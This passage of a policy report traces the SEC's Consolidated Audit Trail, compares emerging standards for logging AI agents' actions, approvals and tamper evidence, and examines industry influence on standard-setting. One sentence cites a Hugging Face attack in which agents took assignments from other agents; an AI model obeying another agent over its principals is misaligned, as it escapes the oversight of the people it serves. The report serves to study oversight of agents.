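The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the audit trail was fully in place. The SEC had proposed the trail 14 years earlier and adopted the rule requiring it 12 years earlier.

Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to write a plan for a database, choose a company to build it, and make their members report to it. Competing organisations had to agree on all of this. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline a year later, and in 2019 they replaced the original contractor, Thesys Technologies, with a subsidiary of FINRA.

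The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page lists statements on the audit trail's status from successive years, including three by the SEC's chairman between 2017 and 2020. In September 2019 the SEC proposed financial incentives for progress, and it later adopted rules that reduced how much of their costs exchanges could recover from brokers if they missed deadlines. Brokers started reporting in 2020, in five phases, after a short delay because of COVID-19.

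The old system also had to stay until the new one was good enough. FINRA kept its Order Audit Trail System running until September 2021, when it was satisfied that members were reporting properly and the new data met accuracy standards. Firms therefore had to support two systems for over a year. The blue sheets are still in use.

### Twenty-seven votes

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the company behind the audit trail, and each has one vote on its operating committee. But most exchanges belong to larger groups. Among the 27 organisations that the SEC listed in April 2026, the votes were:

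| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| New York Stock Exchange | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| FINRA and five other exchanges | 1 each |

Some decisions need a majority, or 14 votes, and others need two-thirds, or 18. The three largest groups have 17 votes, enough for a majority, and all four groups have 21, enough to pass anything over the objections of the other six members. If each group had a single vote, the four would have four votes out of ten. The SEC asked for comments on a change of this kind.

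FINRA has repeatedly complained that the arrangement lets groups of exchanges impose costs on others. FINRA's lawyer, Johnson (2025), told the SEC in a letter that the company had filed a new funding plan in September 2025 over FINRA's objections. FINRA has a financial interest in the dispute, because it shares the system's costs and its subsidiary is paid to run the system.

Brokers have no votes, although they supply much of the data and pay much of the cost. They sit on an advisory committee, which the operating committee can overrule. The trading firm Citadel complained that the advisory committee can be, and has been, "completely ignored". The SEC could not easily give brokers a vote, because an appeals court held in 2022 that the relevant law allowed only the exchanges and FINRA to vote on the operating committee of such a plan.

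### The bill

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, blames the overruns on flawed governance and "insular decision making."

Much of the increase came from higher data volume. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. The first 2025 budget was about 4.4 times the estimate, so if records and events are roughly comparable, the cost per record was less than half of what the SEC had expected. Better governance might have saved money, but it would not have prevented the growth in orders.

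The SEC and the exchanges then cut costs by having the system do less. They relaxed deadlines for linking orders, limited the processing of late records, and moved older raw data to cheaper storage. In March 2026, the SEC approved a spending cap and allowed the deletion of data more than three years old (SEC 2026). The 2026 budget was about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

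Some of these savings affect what investigators can find. Investigators looking into trades from four years ago might now have to rely on brokers' own records and the blue sheets, which contain no cancelled orders. Linking orders a few days later probably makes little difference to most investigations, though it would slow the response to another crash.

In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model for the CAT that divided costs between the exchanges and brokers but let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. On 25 July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the model. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC had not adequately justified the pass-through.

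The ruling left the database running without an approved way to charge for it, so the exchanges used reserves they had already collected. Citadel asked the SEC for new limits on these reserves. The SEC declined to make an immediate rule and said that neither the court's decision nor the plan prohibited using them.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (March 2026) approved a revised fee model, with changes the agency made itself. The exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee on each trade. An exchange may not introduce a new fee that passes its share directly on to its members, although it can still try to recover the cost through its general fees. The power to bill brokers expires on 31 March 2028. Opponents challenged the new model in the same appeals court eight days after the SEC approved it.

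### Taking out the names

Rule 613 originally led to a plan for a database that would link orders to the people behind them. Critics feared hackers and government surveillance. The head of the American Securities Association, which led the industry's opposition, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

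The SEC removed the personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the United States. An amendment in January 2026 made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they had already collected.

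Regulators can still follow one customer's trading across several brokers, because the system gives each customer a code. They have to ask a broker to learn whose code it is. This takes longer, but a thief who copied the database would get trading histories without names. OpenTelemetry similarly offers the option of storing an agent's conversations separately from its traces.

The separation works only if someone keeps the other record. American law requires brokers to keep customer records for set periods and hand them over on request. Few companies that run AI agents have an equivalent duty to keep a customer's identity and link it to a code in a trace.

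### The 2026 proposal

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it chose. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. Randall reports that the plan would cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year.

Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe all supported public funding when the SEC asked for views earlier in the year. Their agreement is striking after years of argument, but all of them could expect relief from the current fees. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also recommended public funding, citing cost overruns and legal uncertainty. FINRA still defended the audit trail itself, telling the SEC in a June letter that the trail serves an "essential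 role" in market oversight (FINRA, 2026).

Public funding may not change who pays in the end. By law, the SEC collects fees from exchanges and FINRA to recover its annual budget. The exchanges and FINRA charge their members, who charge their customers. The main difference is that Congress would decide how much the SEC could spend, and the SEC would have to weigh the audit trail against its other work. That would give it a stronger reason to drop fields it seldom uses, perhaps including some it would need in a rare crisis.

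The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of a federal time standard, check them before the market opens and during the day, and keep logs of the checks for at least three years. Even then, one firm's clock could be 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, so two events less than 100 milliseconds apart could appear in the wrong order.

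Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not announced a date for a final rule. Until it adopts one, the exchanges and FINRA remain in charge.

### Fields, money and the power to compel

Companies have more freedom over their fields in XBRL than in the audit trail. The furniture chain can choose an extension on its own and make its accounts harder to compare, but it has to include the new concept in a public filing. A broker can't stop reporting a type of event, such as cancellations, unless the SEC approves and publishes an exemption or an amendment. The operator of an AI agent has more freedom than either, because it can leave OpenTelemetry's content fields turned off without telling anyone.

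Each project's funding creates a different problem. A company pays for its own XBRL tagging, so it has a reason to buy the cheapest service that the SEC will accept, even if the tags are poor. The exchanges set a joint budget for the audit trail and charged part of it to brokers, so the exchanges had less reason to economise and the brokers had a reason to oppose the whole system. Agent telemetry is closer to XBRL, because each operator pays for its own storage and would usually save money by recording less.

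Governance mattered most when the regulator wanted a change. The SEC can refuse a new version of the XBRL taxonomy. It could also approve, modify or reject the exchanges' plans for the audit trail, but for years it depended on them to write the plans and build the system. Earlier, it had obtained two audit trails by making them conditions of settlements, one with FINRA's predecessor in 1996 and one with a group of options exchanges in 2000. All these powers rested on the SEC's authority over the organisations that ran the records.

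No regulator has that authority over OpenTelemetry. An agency could propose a field for human approval, like any contributor, but it could not block a release that lacked the field. It could instead require the companies it regulates to record the approval, whether or not the convention had a field for it. The SEC's experience suggests that such an order should specify the field and the deadline. After the SEC ordered that a plan be agreed on, it took four years to get an approved plan and another eight to finish the system.

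## Which other bodies are writing standards for agent records, and what would each record?

Internet engineers and security specialists have proposed several formats that a regulator could borrow from when specifying the fields of an agent's log, in addition to OpenTelemetry's conventions and the two drafts meant to support the AI Act (ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1). The new formats are often better than OpenTelemetry's at recording whether an agent had permission or whether someone altered the log later. But none of the five formats in the table below requires both the readable details of an action and the identity of the person who approved it.

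### The IETF's draft on agent identity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can join its mailing lists and comment on drafts for free. Its WIMSE working group works on how programs prove their identity to one another. In September 2026 the group's draft on AI agents, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which the group had adopted. The details below come from the July version of the earlier text.

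Adoption means the group has agreed to work on a text. The group can still change any part of it, and the final text becomes a standard only if the wider IETF approves it.

Most of the text covers how agents log in and get permission to use things. A short section on monitoring requires a lasting log of authorization decisions, with at least these seven items:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
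- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

The second and fourth items would fill gaps in OpenTelemetry's conventions. An investigator could then see that an agent was acting for a particular employee and that a server had allowed the action.

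The list omits the arguments of the tool call, so a log entry that reads "send email, allowed" could meet the minimum without naming the recipient. The omission makes some sense in a text about access, because a server that lets an agent use a mailbox may never see the individual messages.

Kasselman and colleagues are stricter about approval. A user's click to confirm an action in a chat window does not count as authorization by itself. The agent should turn the click into a request to the authorization server, which can ask the user to approve through an app on their phone. Zhao's firm had a similar rule, so a click in the chat window could not justify the email to the newspaper. The existing protocol for such requests fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task, and Kasselman and colleagues note that this may need more design work.

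The text requires the log to be tamper-evident but does not specify a method, and it lets each company decide how long to keep the log. It also does not cover the format of the company's policy. The policy must have version numbers, but the log need not include them, so an auditor could learn that a server allowed an action but not which version of the policy it applied.

Other drafts build on this work. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026) maps the seven items to the fields of a record called a Permit. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, would give every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. An investigator could then be confident that an identifier in an old log did not belong to a different agent at the time.

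### Individual drafts

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and an individual draft has no formal standing at the IETF. It expires after six months unless its author renews it, and according to the notice on its first page, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

These drafts are easy to mistake for standards because they share the IETF's layout and often have official-sounding headers. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but that is the author's own aim. The IETF's page for the first version lists no intended status and no working group.

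*Agent Audit Trail* specifies a full logging format designed for agents. Each entry has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, the outcome, and the hash of the previous entry. An entry for a tool call must also include the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. Optional fields record the policy that governed a decision and any human override, with the operator's role or pseudonym and the reason for the override.

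To protect privacy, the draft forbids storing inputs and outputs in the log. A company that wants to keep the arguments has to store them in a separate system and link them to the log. The hash can reveal a change to the stored arguments, but it can't restore them if the company deletes them.

Hashes also protect privacy less well than Sharif suggests. The draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, but someone can guess short, predictable data and check each guess against the hash. If they know everything about a payment except the amount, and the amount is at most €10,000, they have only a million amounts to try, counting in cents. An ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds.

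The August version includes a useful field that records whether the software wrote an entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can't prove that a check took place first. For high-risk systems, the draft requires an entry before the agent moves money, sends a message or changes a database, and expects a second entry with the result. A weakness is that the software writing the entry also fills in the timing field.

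For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log. Sharif claims in the draft that this component "has no incentive to omit or alter records", but the company that runs it could have a strong incentive to do so.

The draft's legal claims need checking, and a company that relied on its compliance checklist could easily be misled. The August 2026 version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act fully applies, although the EU had postponed the high-risk rules in July. It says Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the final article contains no such requirement. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but that standard is about logging.

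Several other individual drafts address the same problem, and they disagree about how much content to keep:

- *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) would record the tool's name, the decision and the time, but no prompts or sensitive parameters.
- *AIVS* (2026) would record each action with its inputs, outputs and cost. It claims to satisfy the content requirements of the AI Act's Article 19, but that article is about keeping logs and has no list of contents.
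- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, would preserve the agent's conversation in a form that others can verify.

Two more proposals focus on who holds the record and how its parts connect. The *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* would have the company that runs the agent sign each record and pass it to an independent "Evidence Custodian". The custodian would check the hash chain and look for gaps in the sequence, but it would miss actions that the company never recorded. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would link what a user intended to the delegation, permission and action that followed. That link could help in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where agents took assignments from other agents.

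### OWASP's guidance and formats

OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, including widely used Top 10 lists. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for agentic applications, which covers risks and how to reduce them. According to OWASP (2025), the reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, though their involvement does not make the list official policy at any of those bodies. OWASP's record formats are in separate documents.

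The Agent Observability Standard (AOS) does nearly the opposite of OpenTelemetry's defaults. OWASP's *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* calls for spans to record the exact inputs and outputs of every tool call, along with the agent's stated reasoning. Companies may shorten, hash or redact sensitive parts. Traces from a company that redacted little would be far more useful to an investigator, and far more sensitive, than ordinary ones.

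AOS can also send events to security teams in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security logs. The examples in OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* show that agents fit this format awkwardly. The agent is recorded in the user field, with the type "AI Agent", and the person it works for does not appear. The tool's arguments go into a section called "unmapped", which holds data that has no standard field.

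Even within that section, the examples are inconsistent. One stores a database query under `tool_call.arguments`, and another stores the same query several levels deeper, in a list of `inputs`. An investigator who searched only the first location would miss queries stored in the second.

The newer Agent Control Standard (ACS) covers control as well as records. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. Before an agent acts, its software sends a request to a separate program called a Guardian. The Guardian can allow, deny or modify the action, or answer "ask" or "defer". The decision can therefore be recorded before the action happens.

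How much of this reaches the log depends on which parts a company adopts. Under the text proposed for version 0.1.0 of the *Agent Control Standard*, every company must implement a core that includes a hash chain. Several important features are optional "profiles":

- **ACS-Trace** produces OpenTelemetry or OCSF events, including the Guardian's decisions.
- **ACS-Audit** adds a hash of each request's contents.
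- **ACS-Inspect** adds an inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources.
- **ACS-Crypto** adds digital signatures.

Without ACS-Audit, the hash chain only has to cover information about each step, such as that a tool call took place. If it covers only that, someone could change the call's stored arguments without breaking the chain.

The inventory could show which model and tools an agent had on a given day, which model cards cannot. An extension also records changes during a session. But the required fields for a tool are its identifier, name, version, provider and general capability, and don't include spending limits.

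ACS is in public preview at version 0.1, and software to convert its events to OpenTelemetry and OCSF is planned for version 1, according to the project's roadmap. According to the launch announcement on Business Wire, ACS would turn regulatory requirements into concrete technical controls, but a company can conform to the core without producing any trace events.

### MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation

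The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has overseen the Model Context Protocol (MCP) since Anthropic donated it in December 2025. An MCP message that calls a tool contains the tool's name and arguments, so a program placed between the agent and the tool could record both. *Acta Signed Receipts*, a draft that describes MCP as having no built-in auditing, proposes to add it with such a program, but its receipts would omit the request's raw contents. Whether an investigator can recover a tool call's arguments therefore depends on what a company adds to MCP.

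### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

- supporting standards led by industry, and American leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open protocols developed by the wider community
- researching the security and identity of agents

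NIST began by asking the public for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization by 2 April. It planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promised research, guidelines and other deliverables in the following months.

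Neither page proposes a logging format or a list of audit fields. The guidelines NIST describes are voluntary and would inform industry-written standards. Some vendors attribute logging requirements to the initiative, and buyers can ask them which NIST document contains those requirements. NIST's draft documentation templates, NIST AI 300-1, are not logging requirements either.

NIST's concept paper covers much the same subject as the IETF's draft on agent identity. If NIST influences agents' records, it may well start by encouraging companies to record which agent acted and for whom.

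### What each format would record about the refund

The table shows what each format would record about the furniture shop's €4,800 refund. NIST's initiative and MCP are missing because neither defines a log. The last column describes OCSF as OWASP's AOS examples use it, and other software may fill in more OCSF fields.

| | OpenTelemetry | IETF identity draft (July text) | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Control Standard | OCSF in AOS examples |
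|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In development | Adopted by a working group | Individual draft, no standing | Public preview | OCSF 1.8.0, released March 2026 |
| **Who may take part** | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone may comment; the author decides | Anyone | Anyone |
| **Identity** | Agent's name, ID and version, if available | Agent, and the user or system it acts for | Agent's ID and version | Session ID; model and tools with ACS-Inspect | Agent's ID, name and version |
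| **Authority** | No field | Refund allowed or denied | Agent's trust level, but not its refund limit | Optional statement of intent | Not shown |
| **Arguments** | €4,800, if the operator opts in | Not required | Hash only | Hash only, with ACS-Audit | €4,800, in the "unmapped" section |
| **Result** | "Accepted", if the operator opts in | Not required | "Success", and a hash of the tool's reply | An entry for the result; contents not required | "Success", and the tool's reply |
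| **Approval** | No field | Only as part of the authorization decision | Optional record of a human override | Guardian's decision, with ACS-Trace | Not shown |
| **Policy version** | No field | Not required | Optional policy reference | Not required | Not shown |
| **Tamper evidence** | None | Required, by any method | Hash chain; signatures optional | Hash chain; signatures optional | Not shown |

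No column is complete, but a company could combine the identity and authorization fields from the IETF text, the arguments from OpenTelemetry's opt-in fields, and the hash chain from either of the next two columns. It would still have to add its own field for the name of the manager who approved the refund, and make sure the agent could not fill it in.

### How a format usually wins

The quality of a format's fields may matter less than whether companies get it automatically with software they already use. Amazon Security Lake, for example, gathers a company's security logs in one place and stores them in OCSF. According to Splunk's *OCSF Goes Into High Gear with Amazon Security Lake Launch*, the service brought together data from 80 sources. Anyone who sold security software to Amazon's customers then had a reason to support OCSF.

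The makers of a widely used format can also add fields for AI without persuading companies to install anything new. Version 1.8.0 of OCSF added fields for AI operations, which AWS says cover token usage and the roles in an interaction. Token counts help a security team notice unusual activity or cost, but they don't show whether anyone approved an action.

OpenTelemetry benefits from the same effect. *Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes group Kube Agentic Networking, would follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and convert other formats to match. Kubernetes is a common system for running software across many servers. The proposal would also pass along an identifier for the user who delegated authority to the agent. If that became a default, many companies would start recording this identifier, which regulators need, without having to decide to.

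Defaults can also spread fields that matter mainly to engineers. AGNTCY's *Observability SDK* extends OpenTelemetry for systems with several agents, adding measures such as response time, how often agents collaborate successfully, and how accurately they delegate tasks.

A format can also spread through contracts. Shops that accept cards generally follow PCI DSS, a security standard that includes rules on logging, because card companies and banks require it by contract. A large bank could similarly refuse to buy an agent that does not record approvals, and the vendor might then add the feature for all its customers.

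Such a contract would need to name the fields the buyer wants, such as tool arguments, as well as the standard. "Supports ACS" could mean only the core of OWASP's standard, without any of the profiles. It could also mean Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which has the same initials and describes metadata that leaves out raw prompts and tool arguments.

Citing a standard in law is slower, but it can reach companies that have not adopted the standard through defaults or customer pressure. The FAA did this for flight recorders, and the EU plans to do it for AI logging. A law needs a fixed text to cite, so it cannot rely on an individual draft that expires after six months. The IETF's finished standards would be suitable because they have permanent numbers and their text never changes, but the working group's draft on agents has not reached that stage.

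Defaults will probably have the most influence over the next year, because the AI Act's logging rules for most high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. That favours OpenTelemetry and OCSF, which several of the newer projects already use to deliver their records.

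## How do such standards come to serve the companies that write them?

Employees of technology companies write much of the standards for recording what AI agents do, and some of those companies build or run agents themselves. Employees of those companies therefore help decide what evidence a regulator could one day use against their employers. That is a reason for suspicion, but a field missing from a standard proves little by itself, because people who never thought about regulators would leave out many of the same fields.

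Capture occurs when a rule or standard comes to serve those it was meant to constrain. If a company that runs refund agents argued against a field for approvals because the field might expose it to fines, and the standard's writers then dropped the field, that would be capture. The field could also be missing through neglect, because the writers only wanted to diagnose slow services and nobody mentioned approvals. The trace of the furniture shop's €4,800 refund would look the same either way, so the evidence has to come from how people wrote the standard.

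### What the theories predict

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. His explanation depends on who has enough at stake to make an effort. Imagine that a weak logging rule saves each of ten companies €100,000 a year and costs each of a million customers €2 in mistakes that nobody can trace. The customers lose twice as much in total as the companies save, but no customer would send someone to meetings over €2, while a company might well spend part of its €100,000 doing so.

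Stigler was writing about governments' rules. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private standard-setting, including at ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. They argued that technical standards create winners and losers, because companies whose products don't meet a standard must pay to change their products. As well as money and expertise, a company needs early news of proposals and an effective national standards body to represent it if it is to get the standard it wants. Büthe and Mattli found that European companies had an advantage over American ones at ISO and the IEC, because Europe's national bodies worked together better than the fragmented American system did.

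Their work suggests a possibility between capture and neglect, in which companies dominate a committee simply because they turn up, and its standard then deals with the companies' problems and overlooks everyone else's.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Capture | Companies oppose a field that could expose them, the field disappears or becomes optional, and similar decisions keep going their way |
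| Unequal participation | Companies supply most of the people and early drafts, and outsiders lack the time or votes to change them |
| Neglect | Nobody asked for the field, or the default is older than any regulatory use for it, and the authors are willing to add it |

### Who can afford to attend

Experts join JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people involved in the work. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and give very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Large American companies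 can thus join the European bodies themselves and get around the disadvantage that Büthe and Mattli described.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. According to the European Commission, their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the workers' organisation to €1.65 million for the small-business organisation. The grants have to cover work on all kinds of standards, not just those for AI. The four organisations can join the discussions but can't vote on the drafts.

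National delegations vote, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of them. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home, so heading three delegations gives Microsoft less power than three votes would. But it still gives its employees a prominent part in the discussions where each country forms that position.

Academics face a different obstacle. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, argue that academics should take part much more, but that the loss of time for other work is hard to overcome. A researcher who spends a month on a draft standard has a month less for research, while a company's standards officer is hired to do this work.

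An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. One company that pays for a full-time expert could therefore easily have more influence than ten organisations that can only read the drafts.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It found 143 people:

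| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group reached its headline figure, that 55% of members represent corporations or consultancies, by counting consultants with industry. It has some reason to, because consultants don't have to reveal their clients, and its sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak in countries where the companies have no office. But a consultant might also work for a public agency or a small business.

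The count also supports the idea of "Big Tech" domination less than the headline implies. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American companies, about as many as came from civil society. The American companies' representatives came mostly from Microsoft and IBM, which had four each.

To find the members, the researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts or online profiles described as members. They could not confirm everyone's membership. There could easily be a bias in who advertised their role, since a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from mentioning the committee than a civil servant does, though the researchers saw no reason to expect one.

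The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, and all 143 people were members, the search missed 57. The share from corporations and consultancies could then be from 39% to 68%, depending on who those 57 were.

In its first reply, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry still made up the majority and defended this as a functional feature of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, it instead cited a questionnaire, launched within the committee in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the response rate, so the result might reflect who chose to answer.

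Both counts could still be right, because some of the consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry may have described themselves as independent. If seven of the 24 did, the industry share of its sample would fall just below half.

Even the Commission can't easily tell whether industry has a majority, because the membership list it can access names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The evidence shows only that industry has a large presence.

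### Who writes the first draft

Committees often build on a text that someone brings them. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as a starting point. The closer the final standard is to a company's policy, the less the company has to change.

The best-documented case is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and then became the editor of the corresponding item at JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for it to serve as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. The Commission assessed it and ruled it unsuitable. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping only what fitted the Act.

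This looks like an attempt to turn an industry-edited text into European law, and it largely failed. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and late standards were a main reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules. Some interviewees suspected that companies had wanted the delay. Nobody has shown that they did, although a company could have benefited from the delay without having wanted it.

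The logging standards are open to the same kind of influence, because the European draft makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 binding, and that document comes from SC 42, the international committee on AI. In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and the four organisations the EU pays had no automatic right to take part. JTC 21's progress chart listed editors for seven ISO/IEC standards related to its work, and six of those editors represented corporations.

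### What stays optional, and what falls outside the scope

The expert who sat on both committees also told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC texts to recommendations ("should") instead of requirements ("shall"). Only requirements help a company obtain the presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

The ISO/IEC logging draft fits this description because it leaves so much optional, but the reason could also be more innocent: one standard has to suit very different systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's cases don't concern logging. An outsider would need earlier drafts and the comments on them to tell the two explanations apart. Those might show whether a requirement ("shall") had become a recommendation ("should") and who had asked for the change.

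Companies can also benefit when a standard's definitions exclude an awkward subject. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company that uses an AI agent for recruitment could weigh harm to rejected applicants against the profit from faster screening.

The definition matters for logs because providers would choose which events to record based on their own assessment of risk, and a provider that considered only its own losses might leave out harm to applicants. According to the same expert, nobody at SC 42 challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21. This suggests a lack of outsiders at SC 42 as much as a deliberate plan, because a committee made up mostly of companies could easily find a company's view of risk natural.

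### Who pays to see the work

Standards bodies sell their documents, and protecting that income also helps keep their discussions private. The European Commission argued that it must refuse public access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said that anyone proposing to publish the committees' membership would have to assess the effect on the two bodies' business model. As a result, the public can't see which company asked for a change to the logging draft. Even some members have trouble getting access to the documents. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months.

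The secrecy has limits. JTC 21 has a public website and newsletter, its chair published a chart of its work in progress, and anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. The code of conduct is also narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory's quotation suggests. It stops participants from naming one another without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

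Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on public access to finished harmonised standards, but not on access to minutes or lists of participants.

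Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their standards was meaningful. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent.

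### Who runs OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry works far more openly, though vendors still employ many of the people who lead it. Its nine-member Governance Committee sets the project's scope and priorities. Under the charter (OpenTelemetry, 2024), no company may have more than two members on the committee. Candidates need endorsements from people at three different companies, and employers may not ask people to vote for them.

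The voters are mainly people with at least 20 contributions in the past year, along with those who approve changes. OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2026 Governance Committee Election Results* (2026) reports that 345 of the 836 eligible people voted. A company whose engineers contribute a lot can therefore have many votes, but the cap limits it to two of the nine seats.

The Technical Committee, which is responsible for technical development, has fewer limits of this kind. OpenTelemetry sets no time limit on its members' terms and no maximum size for the committee, and existing members vote in new ones. OpenTelemetry listed these employers for the committee's ten members before the October 2025 governance election:

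| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Lightstep | 2 |
| Microsoft | 2 |
| Dynatrace, Google, Meta, New Relic, Snowflake and Splunk | 1 each |

Half of the ten worked for Dynatrace, Lightstep, New Relic or Splunk, which sell observability tools, software that collects and displays telemetry. Three more worked for Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services include such tools. The Governance Committee then included people from Cisco, Lightstep and Microsoft. People have since changed jobs, sometimes to the same kind of company. In OpenTelemetry (2026), a member of the Technical Committee describes working on the project first for New Relic and now for Grafana Labs, another observability company.

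Two people, lmolkova and trask on GitHub, maintain the conventions for generative AI. Both worked for Microsoft, according to the 2025 list. OpenTelemetry says they also maintain its Python code for generative AI. Such code can matter as much as the conventions, because a field that no library fills in will never appear in a trace. People who maintain both could quietly favour the fields their employer wanted, but they can also make sure the conventions work in practice. The code is public, so anyone can compare it with the conventions.

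Microsoft sells AI agents as well as tools for monitoring them, so it could gain from weak records. But many companies that sell only observability tools charge by the amount of data they receive, so they would usually earn more if customers recorded every prompt and tool argument. If they had captured OpenTelemetry for that purpose, its content fields would probably be on by default.

Vendors may also accept the existing default of leaving out content because a shop might reject a monitoring tool that started copying customers' complaints as soon as it was installed. Google left the content of requests out of its own traces in 2010, long before regulators took an interest in AI agents, so the default looks more like a habit that engineers carried over than a defence against regulators.

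### Pull request 4959

On 18 March 2026, a contributor called thegoo submitted *OTEP: Agent Telemetry Semantic Conventions*, which proposed a layer of conventions for agents above the existing ones for generative AI. It included a span for guardrail checks and another for cases where a person changed or overrode an agent's output. The second would have helped an investigator see that a manager had reduced a refund proposed by an agent, though it might not have recorded a manager approving the refund without changing it.

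The maintainer trask replied the same day with a list of eight features that the conventions already had, such as spans for agents, tool calls and MCP. In trask's view, most of the remaining ideas were already under discussion, and two had draft changes waiting for review. trask asked thegoo to look through this work and join the group's weekly call.

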